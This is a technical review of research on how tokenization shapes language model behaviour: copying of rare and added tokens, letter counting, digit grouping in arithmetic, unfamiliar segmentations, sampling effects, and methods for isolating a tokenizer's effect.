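Rare tokens differ from common ones in many ways, including length, meaning and language. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) changed frequency alone. They duplicated each token in a vocabulary of 16,000. Each time a token occurred in the text, they picked one of its two copies at random, with equal probability, to show the model. Each copy was therefore half as frequent as the original token but had the same meaning and uses.

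The original model had a perplexity of 21.9, and the model with twins had 22.7. The researchers added the probabilities of the two twins together so that the second model was not penalised for choosing the wrong one. If the model had learned nothing about one twin from the other, its perplexity should have been close to 25.3, which is what the original model reached after training on half the data. Instead, it almost matched the original model trained on 85% of the data. A model with a duplicated vocabulary therefore requires roughly 17% more data to reach the same perplexity.

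The twins started with unrelated random embeddings, which became more similar during training. Their average cosine similarity reached about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and it was higher for frequent tokens. The embeddings of rare twins stayed further apart, probably because they had too few updates to lose their random starting values. Once the embeddings are similar, the rest of the model processes the twins alike. When Schäfer and colleagues trained the model further on language-understanding tasks using only one twin of each pair, it scored 71% with either twin.

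Halving every token's frequency thus does limited harm on average. Frequency could explain a sharp drop in copying only if the difference were much larger than twofold, or if the tokens were so rare that each training example makes a noticeable difference.

In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) changed token frequencies by changing the vocabulary size. A tokenizer with 24,000 tokens already gives nearly all of the 2,500 most common English words their own token. A larger vocabulary mostly adds tokens for rarer words, which would otherwise be split into more frequent pieces. The table shows the model's average loss per word for the rarest 20,000 words. A word's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses.

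| Parameters, without embeddings | Training tokens | Loss with 24,000-token vocabulary | Loss with 196,000-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 10 billion | 11.18 | 13.40 |
| 85 million | 30 billion | 10.20 | 11.79 |
| 450 million | 10 billion | 9.69 | 12.76 |

In the first row, the larger vocabulary raises the loss on rare words by 2.2, which makes the typical rare word about nine times less probable. But the overall loss falls from 3.18 to 3.14, because the model gets better at predicting common words, which make up about three quarters of the text.

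Chung and Kim found that with the larger vocabulary, more training text reduced the loss on rare words by 1.6, while a larger model reduced it by only 0.6. With the smaller vocabulary, the larger model helped more than the extra text. This suggests that the added rare tokens mainly lack training examples. However, the study measured the prediction of ordinary text, and copying from a prompt may respond differently.

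### Four explanations of the drop

**Lower training frequency** is the obvious candidate. It explains the gradual decline in copying over the old vocabulary. It could also explain why the added tokens are copied less well, because they come from text that was nearly half non-English, while only 8% of the model's training data was non-English. But the added block begins with the most frequent pairs that GPT-4's tokenizer had not merged. Even if these pairs are about one-sixth as frequent in Llama's training data, some could still be more common there than the last tokens of the old vocabulary. In that case, if frequency were the only cause, copying would improve where the added tokens begin.

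Later merges may resolve this conflict. Token 100256, a space followed by the first byte of many Arabic letters, was a very frequent pair when Meta's tokenizer created it. Later merges joined it to the bytes that complete those letters, so it is probably much rarer in the final tokenized text, like other intermediate tokens. The same may be true of many tokens near the start of the block.

**Incomplete characters** could lower copying accuracy even for well-trained tokens. An incomplete token holds only some of a character's bytes, so in valid text a neighbouring token must supply the rest. In a prompt of random tokens, the neighbour almost never does. The model has also learned that only certain tokens can follow an incomplete one, so it may favour those over the token it should copy.

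Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, tested incomplete tokens separately from under-trained ones. They ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only incomplete tokens from the better-trained half. They joined these into pairs that form valid text but mix scripts, so each pair was very unlikely to have occurred in training. As a control, they replaced each token with a complete one that had slightly less training. They counted a phrase as a failure only if the model could not repeat it in any of three prompts.

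| Model | Complete tokens | Incomplete tokens | Same phrases as the incomplete tokens, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0% | 73% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 38% | 14% |
| EXAONE-3.0-7.8B | 26% | 79% | 52% |
| Command-R | 9% | 56% | 57% |

For Llama, incomplete tokens clearly cause errors that a lack of training cannot explain. But its vocabulary has only 1,224 of them, which would make up 4.4% of the added block even if all of them were in it. They could contribute a lot to a dip at the very start of the block, where the first three tokens are all incomplete, but they cannot explain low accuracy across the whole block.

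**Unfamiliar mixtures of scripts** are another difference between the two parts of the vocabulary. A prompt of old tokens is mostly English and code, while a prompt from the added block can put Arabic, Thai, Cyrillic and Japanese side by side. The last column of the table is evidence against this explanation for Llama. Those phrases contain the same mixtures of scripts and are tokenized in a way the tokenizer would never produce, yet the model failed on only 3%. But a short phrase in an ordinary question is a milder test than 31 random tokens, so mixed scripts may still make copying somewhat worse in the copying experiment.

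**Crowding among output vectors** would make the model choose a token whose vector is similar to the target's. Suppose two tokens have output vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). If the final hidden state h is (5, 1), their scores are 5.1 and 4.9, so the first token is only 1.2 times as probable as the second. A small change of h to (5, −1) makes the second token more probable. If the output vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the original h would make the first token 55 times as probable as the second.

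Rare tokens are likely to be crowded because their unembeddings drift in the same direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tracked a small model's token vectors as it trained on Wikipedia articles. The rare tokens' vectors degenerated first, followed by those of more common tokens. Land and Bartolo found that the tokens added to Rakuten 7B, a Japanese version of Mistral's model, form a separate cluster when plotted by their indicators. That cluster may reflect a shorter period of training, because Rakuten's developers added the tokens to a finished model, whereas Meta's added tokens were in the vocabulary from the start of training.

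Low frequency partly causes crowding, but common tokens can also be crowded. Schäfer and colleagues found that frequent twins had the most similar embeddings. If the same is true of their unembeddings, a model could reproduce the correct twin less reliably for common tokens than for rare ones.

Lower frequency, including the effect of later merges, seems the most likely main cause of the drop. Incomplete characters probably add to it at the start of the block. The evidence for crowding is indirect, and the evidence for mixed scripts is the weakest.

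### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most useful experiment would compare old and added tokens that occur equally often in the model's training text. If the model copies both equally well, frequency explains the drop. This would need a new model with an extended vocabulary and open training data. For Llama, researchers could match tokens by Land and Bartolo's indicator, as Jang and colleagues did, but this is less reliable because the indicator comes from the same vectors whose effect the experiment is supposed to explain.

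If a gap remained after matching, the next step would be to leave out tokens that contain incomplete characters and build each prompt from a single script. GPT-4's vocabulary already contains Cyrillic tokens, so a test could compare old and added Cyrillic tokens. Results for later parts of the added block would also help, because accuracy should recover after the first few thousand added tokens if incomplete characters cause most of the drop.

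The wrong answers also help identify why copying failed. If the model produces a token whose unembedding is close to the target's, crowding is a likely cause. If it produces another token from the prompt, it has probably failed to recognise the prefix and copied from the wrong place.

The cleanest test of frequency would be a variation on the twin experiment in which one twin appears in 99% of cases and the other in 1%. The two would still match in meaning, script, length and completeness, so any difference in copying accuracy must come from their frequency. By varying the 1%, researchers could also find out how many examples a token needs before a model copies it reliably.

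### Is copying a symbolic algorithm?

Much research on the inner workings of models assumes that they contain circuits, groups of components that together carry out a definite procedure. Induction heads are a standard example. Niu and colleagues argue from their results that copying is not a symbolic algorithm of this kind.

1. A symbolic algorithm treats its symbols as interchangeable, so it should copy every token equally well.
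2. Language models copy frequent tokens better than rare ones.
3. The difference remains in larger models and after more training, so it is not a passing stage.

They accept that copying random sequences goes beyond memorization, but they describe the ability as "still statistical and generalization-based in nature".

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) state the first step precisely in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Let π be a relabelling that consistently replaces each token with another. Relabelling does not change the copying rule, so if "a b … a" leads to "b", then "u v … u" leads to "v". A model f that follows the rule therefore satisfies f(π(x)) = π(f(x)) for every prompt x. The Llama and Pythia models do not satisfy this equation, since replacing common tokens with rare ones makes them less accurate.

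But the equation applies to the whole model, including its embeddings and unembeddings. A copying circuit lies between them and works only with vectors. In Musat and colleagues' analysis, an attention head can find a match by comparing token embeddings, using the same operation for every token. If two embeddings are nearly the same, the head can select the wrong position. If it selects the right position but the target's unembedding is poor, another token can still get the highest score. In either case, a fully general circuit would fail on certain tokens even though it treats all tokens the same way.

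The replacement experiments support this objection. Tang and colleagues showed, for thousands of strings in each of ten models, that models can usually repeat a string once other tokens spell it. Since the copying procedure works on the same text with better-trained tokens, the procedure itself probably did not fail. These experiments used explicit requests to repeat a string, though, and models may handle such requests differently from a bare pattern of random tokens.

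Niu and colleagues' best reply to the view that poor vectors are only a sign of too little training is the third step of their argument, but the persistent gap it relies on is compatible with both views. They reason that more training should improve the vectors and close the gap if that view were right, but in Pythia the gap stopped shrinking after about 20,000 training steps. This rules out a temporary shortage of training. A rare token's disadvantage is lasting, though, because the token gets the same small share of the updates at step 140,000 as at step 20,000, and optimizer bias can hold its score down throughout.

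The objection explains the results with filler less well, because the filler tokens were common words with well-trained vectors. But those results are evidence only against the simplest algorithm, which matches just the current token. A general procedure could match a longer sequence of tokens, with its predictions becoming less certain as the match gets weaker.

Researchers could test the two views more directly by measuring where induction heads attend when the tokens are rare. If the heads attend to the correct position but the model still gives the wrong answer, the error arises later, perhaps in the unembedding. If they spread their attention over the wrong positions, researchers could replace the rare tokens' embeddings with distinct, well-trained ones and rerun the prompt. A general circuit should then find the correct position, but the replacement should not help in the same way if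 the model relies on learned facts about particular tokens.

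## How the cutting of text into tokens affects spelling, counting and arithmetic

A model can copy a well-trained token perfectly and still miscount its letters. Copying only requires recognising the token as a whole, but spelling, counting and arithmetic depend on the characters inside it, which the tokenizer replaces with a single index.

### Counting letters

Suppose a vocabulary contains "probable", "prob", "able" and each individual letter. The table shows what a model needs in order to count the letter "b" in "probable" under three ways of splitting the word into tokens.

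| Segmentation | What the model must know | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| probable | This token contains two "b"s | Recall one number |
| prob, able | Each token contains one "b" | Recall two numbers and add them |
| p, r, o, b, a, b, l, e | Nothing about the inside of a token | Find the matching tokens and count them |

In the first two cases, the model must already have learned how its tokens are spelled. Training text rarely spells words out, so most of the model's evidence of spelling is indirect, such as misspellings and related words that the tokenizer splits differently.

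Models learn a lot from this evidence. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read letters from the internal vectors of 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the probes on new words and compared them with predictors that used only superficial facts, such as a word's length. In every model, the probes were better than these predictors at identifying a word's first, last and most frequent letter. About 70% of that advantage was already present in the token embeddings.

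When the prompt included a question about the word, a probe could read more of this information at the end of the prompt, and this effect was stronger in larger models. For example, a probe could not read a word's length from the word's own tokens, but could read it at the end of a prompt with a question about length. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the larger models compute something new or only put information they already have into a form that a probe can read.

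A model can also represent the correct answer internally but fail to give it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word, when the answer was always one, two or three. The models had to answer in a single step, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes could recover the count from the early and middle layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered the correct answer's score.

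The probe result may be partly an artefact of word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any letter and a probe can predict the count fairly well from length alone. Acharya and colleagues found that their counting probes beat the simple predictors only after they chose words that ruled out such shortcuts. The evidence about the last layers is stronger, because Datta and colleagues replaced internal vectors and measured how the answer changed.

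### Do the boundaries make a difference?

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters and allowed only a number as the answer. The table shows accuracy and two correlations, each averaged over the models. A negative correlation means accuracy falls as the quantity rises.

| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o | Correlation with number of tokens | Correlation with length of the token that holds the letter |
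|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.05 | |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.14 | |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens hardly matters for counting one letter. The length of the word (a correlation of −0.21 with correctness) and the size of the correct answer (−0.31) matter more. Token boundaries have a clearer effect on finding positions, since a letter in a long token could be in more places. But even a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in correctness.

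*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on counting the characters in a word. Without written reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words with one token and 46.2% of those with six or more. With written reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. However, words with more tokens also tend to have more letters, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of token count from that of word length.

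The comparison with random strings is fairer because the strings had the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Across all tasks and settings, scores on English and random text differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random text was easier in 23 of those 25. This supports the view that long tokens hide letters, but in most comparisons the effect was too small to detect.

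Strong models now count the letters of ordinary words correctly most of the time. In Larni and colleagues' test of word length, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% when the prompt included four examples. A model can also avoid the problem by first writing the word one letter at a time, which gives each letter its own token, or by running a short program.

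Consumer AI products still make mistakes in quick answers. In April 2026, the ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could count the "r"s in "strawberry", a question that had become a popular joke about AI. TechRadar (2026) reported that it still failed when users asked about "cranberry". Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *AI keeps whiffing on this simple question*, found that Google's AI Overview suggested that "Google" contains the letter "p".

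Finding a place in a long text by counting characters remains much harder, at least for models of moderate size. When Larni and colleagues asked eight models for the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time.

### Adding numbers in groups of three

GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for some three-digit numbers but not for others. The vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share has a token for every number of up to three digits, and its tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The grouping could also start from the right, as it does when people write commas in large numbers. The table shows both groupings for 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

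| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With groups from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it:

1. 080 + 456 = 536
2. 302 + 529 = 831
3. 8 + 3 = 11

With groups from the left, the same method gives different pieces:

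1. 0 + 6 = 6
2. 208 + 945 = 1153, so write 153 and carry 1
3. 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183

The digits are correct, but they come in the groups 1183, 153 and 6, while the answer's tokens are 118, 315 and 36. To write "315", the model must take the last digit of 1183 and the first two digits of 153, and then join the remaining 3 to the 6. It also writes the answer from left to right, so it must work out the carry before writing the digits that cause it.

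This shift happens when a final carry makes the answer one digit longer than both numbers, which pushes digits across the token boundaries. With groups from the right, the extra digit affects only the left end of the answer. A carry that does not lengthen the answer causes no shift. If the second number is 1529456, the middle groups still add up to 1153 and carry 1, but the first groups now give 830 + 152 + 1 = 983. The answer is 983 · 153 · 6, and every group lines up.

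Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether the direction in which digits are grouped affects addition in OpenAI's models of March 2023. They used 90 random sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, preceded by eight solved examples. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they added commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

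Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas when they marked groups from the right, so the commas probably did not help just because they were familiar. Separators that marked groups from the left added just as many tokens but did not help, so the benefit probably did not come from giving the model more tokens to compute with either.

In a larger test with GPT-3.5, the errors came from sums whose answers were longer than both numbers. Accuracy on these sums was only 8.25% when digits were grouped from the left. Whenever a wrong answer had the right length, its first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the worked sum, the fourth digit is the one that has to move from the first group into the second token. The number of carries made no clear difference.

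When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 sums. In 600 of these sums, the two numbers had different lengths, so their digit groups did not line up. The model still made few errors, perhaps because the answer's groups matched those of the longer number.

### Number tokens in later models

Developers still split numbers in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for one to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, a choice its developers base on Singh and Strouse's findings.

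Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers and changed how the digits were grouped without changing the text. Accuracy rose from 36.5% with groups from the left to 70.2% with groups from the right. This is better evidence than the test with commas, which added characters to the text. It also shows that the problem persisted after the GPT models of 2023.

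Larger tokens also change what a model must produce at each step. To answer 347 + 231, a model that writes single digits can work out the answer one digit at a time, but a model with a token for each three-digit number must produce "578" at once. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models on three-digit sums with every combination of input and output tokens. They reversed the digits so that carries ran in the same direction as the writing.

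Models that output single digits learned faster and more reliably, however their input numbers were split into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens cause most of the difference. The accuracy figures in the table, which cover the five best saved models of each kind, fit this conclusion less well.

| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
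| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Only models that both read and wrote whole numbers did much worse, so the input tokens matter too. Singh and Strouse's results also suggest this. GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy when it first repeated the problem with digits grouped from the right, but recovered less when only its answer used that grouping.

Leading models now do short calculations almost perfectly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without written working. Long numbers were still a problem for the leading models of 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro with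 code execution avoided a significant drop in accuracy as the numbers got longer.

### The same text in unusual tokens

A tokenizer always cuts a given text in the same way, so training covers only a small part of the possible segmentations. Zheng and colleagues tested how well three models perform on other segmentations. They either picked a random segmentation finer than the standard one or split the whole prompt into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

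| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some scores fell much more than the average. When text was split into single characters, Qwen's score on Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 72.4% to 45.8%. Still, a model that knew nothing about how its tokens are spelled could not do this well, because it could not connect the letters of a word with the token it had learned.

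Splitting text into characters sometimes improved Llama's results. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Counting improved only modestly even though every letter had its own token, so most of Llama's counting errors had some other cause, such as losing track of the count.

On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and text manipulation, all three models did worse when their input was split into single characters. Llama, for example, fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. Visible letters help with some tasks, but the unfamiliar input also hurts performance, and this harm can outweigh the benefit.

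Models learn to answer such prompts mainly when developers train a base model on instructions and responses. Zheng and colleagues found that base models often continued prompts split into single characters with text that fit the meaning but contained garbled words such as "haviin" and "hoome". They suggest that the models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings. A base model continues in the same style, while a model trained on instructions treats the prompt as someone else's text and answers normally. This may also explain why shuffled merges barely affected multiple-choice answers in Sawada and Goyal's experiment but ruined the continuations of scientific papers.

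Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, traced how this ability develops in OLMo-2-7B. Early in training, an unusual segmentation of a prompt changed the model's internal vectors a lot. This effect shrank during training in every layer they examined except the last, but never disappeared. On a set of programming problems, performance with unusual segmentations improved slowly during the main training, then jumped when the developers trained the model on instructions. Performance with standard tokens also jumped then, so part of the gain reflects a better model overall.

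They also tested, in effect, whether the model could copy text across segmentations. The prompt contained a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in standard tokens, and stated that the two were identical. The first copy reduced the average loss on the second from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats per token, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 8% to 94%. An induction head that matches only identical tokens could not explain this. Most of the tokens in the two copies differed, so the model must also have recognised different tokens as the same text.

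### Splitting words and sampling

Segmentation can also change how often a model writes a word, depending on how the software picks each token. Two common settings for this are temperature and top-K. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that are already probable. Top-K sampling limits the choice to the K most probable tokens.

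Suppose a model should write "apple", "bacon", "beans", "carrots" or "cheese", each with a probability of 20%. If every word is one token, a temperature of 0.8 changes nothing, because all five are equally probable. If the tokenizer instead splits off the first letter, the model first chooses between "a" at 20%, "b" at 40% and "c" at 40%. The temperature changes these to 17.4%, 41.3% and 41.3%, so "apple" becomes less likely than the other words. If the software keeps only the two most probable tokens, "apple" cannot appear.

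With a temperature of 1 and no limit on tokens, the split makes no difference. The probability of "bacon" is still 20%, which is 40% for "b" times 50% for "acon".

A small experiment with nanoGPT, an open program for training models like GPT-2, tested the effect on real text. One model used an ordinary BPE tokenizer, and the other used one that always separated a "c" at the start of a word, so that "cat" became "c" and "at". The table shows how much more often the second model wrote words beginning with "c".

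| Temperature | Tokens considered | Difference in share of words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0 points |
| 1 | Top 200 | 3 points |
| 0.8 | Top 200 | 6 points |

With the last setting, the share rose from about 4% to 10%. In the second model, the token "c" has the combined probability of all words that begin with it, so it is nearly always among the top 200. The model then chooses from another 200 tokens to continue the word. In the first model, if a rare word such as "cobalt" has its own token, it has to reach the top 200 by itself.

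This was a deliberately extreme change to the tokenizer. A model trained with a single token for "cat" has little reason to write "c" and then "at". The effect should mainly appear with words that the standard tokenizer splits, such as rare words that share a prefix. The experiment does not show how large the effect is in big models with ordinary vocabularies.

### Telling a boundary failure from a rare-token failure

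When a model makes a mistake with a word or number, the cause may be an under-trained token or a misplaced token boundary. Splitting the string into single characters can't distinguish between these causes, because it replaces the under-trained token and moves the boundaries at the same time. A better test keeps the string the same and changes its segmentation in two stages.

1. Ask the model to repeat the string in its standard tokens.
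2. Give the model the actual task, such as counting letters or adding, with the same tokens.
3. Replace the tokens with well-trained ones whose boundaries are no better suited to the task. For example, 830 · 208 · 0 could become 83 · 020 · 80.
4. Repeat the task with boundaries that suit it, such as single letters or groups of three from the right.

| Test | Rare-token failure | Boundary failure |
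|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string, standard tokens | Fails | Succeeds |
| Do the task, standard tokens | Fails | Fails |
| Do the task, other well-trained tokens | Improves | Still fails |
| Do the task, suitable boundaries | Improves | Improves |

A string can have both problems, in which case the replacement tokens in the third stage would let the model repeat the string but not do the task.

Unfamiliar segmentations also lower performance in general, so the test needs a comparison group of strings that the model normally handles well. If accuracy on these strings falls by 10 points in the third stage while accuracy on the failing strings stays the same, the new tokens have probably offset a drop of about 10 points on the failing strings.

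Earlier experiments cover parts of this test. Tang and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B could repeat most of its problem strings when they were spelled with other tokens, which fits a rare-token failure. The results on digit grouping fit a boundary failure. Numbers of up to three digits are common tokens in either grouping, and when Singh and Strouse used merge order to estimate token frequency, they found no strong effect on arithmetic. Neither experiment included the third stage, so it would still be useful to compare the two causes directly on the same strings.

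## Measuring the tokenizer's effect with everything else held fixed

Changing the tokens in a prompt shows how a trained model performs on an unfamiliar segmentation, but not how the model would have turned out if it had been trained with a different tokenizer. Comparing existing models doesn't show this either, because models such as Llama and Qwen also differ in training data, architecture and length of training.

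The effect of a tokenizer is the difference between a model and the one that the same architecture, data and training procedure would have produced with another tokenizer. Most researchers estimate it by training models that differ only in their tokenizers. Lesci and colleagues found a way to estimate the effect of including a token in the vocabulary without training a second model.

### One token in or out of the vocabulary

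Suppose "hello" is a token in a model's vocabulary. Without it, the tokenizer would split the word into "he" and "llo", and the word's probability would be the product of the probabilities of these two tokens. For any token v, let Y₁(v) be the log probability that a model trained with v gives to v's characters, averaged over the contexts in which they occur. Let Y₀(v) be the same average for a model trained without v. The effect of including v is

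ψ(v) = Y₁(v) − Y₀(v).

Lesci and colleagues prove that this effect is zero if training always produces a perfect model, whatever the tokenizer. Suppose "hello" has a 1% chance of coming next. If "hello" is a single token, a perfect model gives it 1%. If it is split in two, the model might give 4% to "he" and then 25% to "llo", which multiply to the same 1%. So any nonzero effect comes from imperfect learning. At the other extreme, an untrained model that gives all 32,000 tokens the same probability makes a two-token word 32,000 times less probable than a word with its own token, a difference of 10.4 nats.

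A trained model gives a string's log probability either with that string in the vocabulary or without it, but not both. Comparing tokens in the vocabulary with strings outside it would mix the effect of inclusion with that of frequency, because BPE picks the more frequent strings. Lesci and colleagues instead use the order in which BPE adds tokens. They run BPE well past the intended vocabulary size K to find which tokens would have come next. The last tokens inside the cutoff and the first ones outside it have similar frequencies, and the choice of K is arbitrary. If log probability otherwise changes smoothly along the merge order, a jump at K must come from inclusion in the vocabulary.

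This method is called regression discontinuity. It fits the equation

Y(v) = f(k) + ψ W(v),

where k is the token's position in the merge order, f is a straight line, and W(v) is 1 for tokens inside the cutoff and 0 for those outside. The fit chooses the line and the jump ψ that give the smallest total squared error over a window of 5,000 tokens around the cutoff.

The main experiment used a model with 57 million non-embedding parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The average log probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the cutoff and −10.60 for those just outside. Having its own token therefore made a string about 17 times as probable, a difference of 2.88 nats. The estimate was stable as long as the window included at least 1,000 tokens on each side of the cutoff, and more flexible curves gave similar results.

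The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, but about the same with 32,000 and 128,000. It was also smaller in larger models. At 850 million parameters it was around 1 nat, which makes a string about 2.7 times as probable. But it differed little between 340 and 850 million parameters, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow.

More training did not remove the effect. In the small model, the effect fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps, then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000. This is surprising because a model that predicts text better should be closer to a perfect model, which would not show the effect. All these models are small and trained mostly on English, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

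The result seems to conflict with Chung and Kim's finding that a larger vocabulary makes rare words harder to predict. One possible explanation is that the longer tokens in a large vocabulary absorb most occurrences of the shorter tokens they contain, so strings just outside the cutoff split into pieces that are themselves rare. Rare words in a small vocabulary would split into more common pieces. Neither study tested this explanation.

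### Why Llama 3's boundary is a different case

The tokens on both sides of the boundary where Llama 3's added block begins are in the vocabulary, so the drop in copying accuracy there can't be an effect of inclusion, even though it looks like the same kind of jump.

The tokens on either side also differ in language, frequency and the share of incomplete characters, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much each contributes.

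A proper cutoff test for Llama 3 would compare the last tokens added to its ordinary vocabulary, which ends at index 128,000, with the tokens that Meta's next merges would have created. Meta has not published those. Lesci and colleagues had the same problem with open models such as Pythia and OLMo, so they trained their own models.

### Equal text, equal tokens or equal compute

Training whole models avoids the need for a cutoff. However, two tokenizers usually turn the same text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers can't keep the amount of text, the number of tokens and the amount of computation all equal.

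In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models, each with a different published tokenizer, on the same number of tokens, about 100 billion. That came to 100 GB of text for the model that reads single bytes and 471 GB for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. They considered it worse to give each model the same amount of text, because the models would then train for different numbers of steps, and some would get too much or too little training for a fair comparison.

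Equal compute takes account of the fact that tokens differ in cost. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, use this formula for the number of operations per training token:

C = 96 l h² (1 + s/(6h) + V/(16lh)).

Here l is the number of layers, h the length of the vectors, s the number of tokens in a sequence and V the vocabulary size. Multiplying C by the average number of tokens per word gives the compute per word. A larger vocabulary increases the compute per token but usually reduces the number of tokens. In the experiments, increasing the vocabulary beyond 50,000 tokens always raised the total compute. German text required up to 68% more compute with an English tokenizer than with a multilingual one.

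In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) compared models with equal training compute. SuperBPE starts as ordinary BPE, then allows merges across spaces, so a phrase like "by the way" can become one token. All their models have a 200,000-token vocabulary and can take in the same amount of text at once. The text column in the table follows from the number of training steps and the sequence length. Bits per byte measures prediction loss independently of how a tokenizer splits the text, and lower is better.

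| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Text seen | Compute per byte when in use | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 8.1 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7465 |
| SuperBPE | 8.1 billion | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.7482 |
| Larger SuperBPE | 11.3 billion | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.7445 |

The smaller SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 tasks, and the BPE model averaged 39.8%. But the SuperBPE model also trained on 41% more text for the same compute. A developer with a fixed budget can count the extra text as a benefit of the tokenizer, but it confounds any test of whether longer tokens help a model learn more from each sentence. The larger SuperBPE model trained on the same amount of text as the BPE model and used the same compute, but it has more parameters.

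Parameter counts are difficult to equalise too. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the TokSuite models have identical inner layers but range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in total because their vocabularies differ in size.

Scores also vary by chance, since training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different results. Altıntaş and colleagues reduced this variation by giving a token the same starting vector in every model whose vocabulary contains it. Many other studies train only one model per tokenizer, so some of the differences they report are probably random.

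### English and other languages

In one of the first large comparisons, Ali and colleagues built 24 tokenizers, half for English and half for five European languages, and trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model with each. Two more models used GPT-2's tokenizer. Average accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 50.8% on the English tasks, and from 39.4% to 41.4% for the multilingual models. GPT-2's tokenizer was second best in English and worst in the multilingual comparison.

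Accuracy varied far more on single tasks. It ranged from 50% to 59% on an English science quiz, from 37% to 49% on a French reasoning test, and from 15% to 43% on a German classification test. These gaps overstate the effect somewhat, because they compare the best of about a dozen models with the worst. Even if all the models were equally good, chance would typically separate the best and worst scores by about three times the random variation in a single score.

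Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, checked whether tokenizers keep their ranking when the model gets larger. They used six existing tokenizers to train models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on mostly English text. They then trained each model further to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. Reasoning scores are percentages, while translation scores count errors, so a lower translation score is better.

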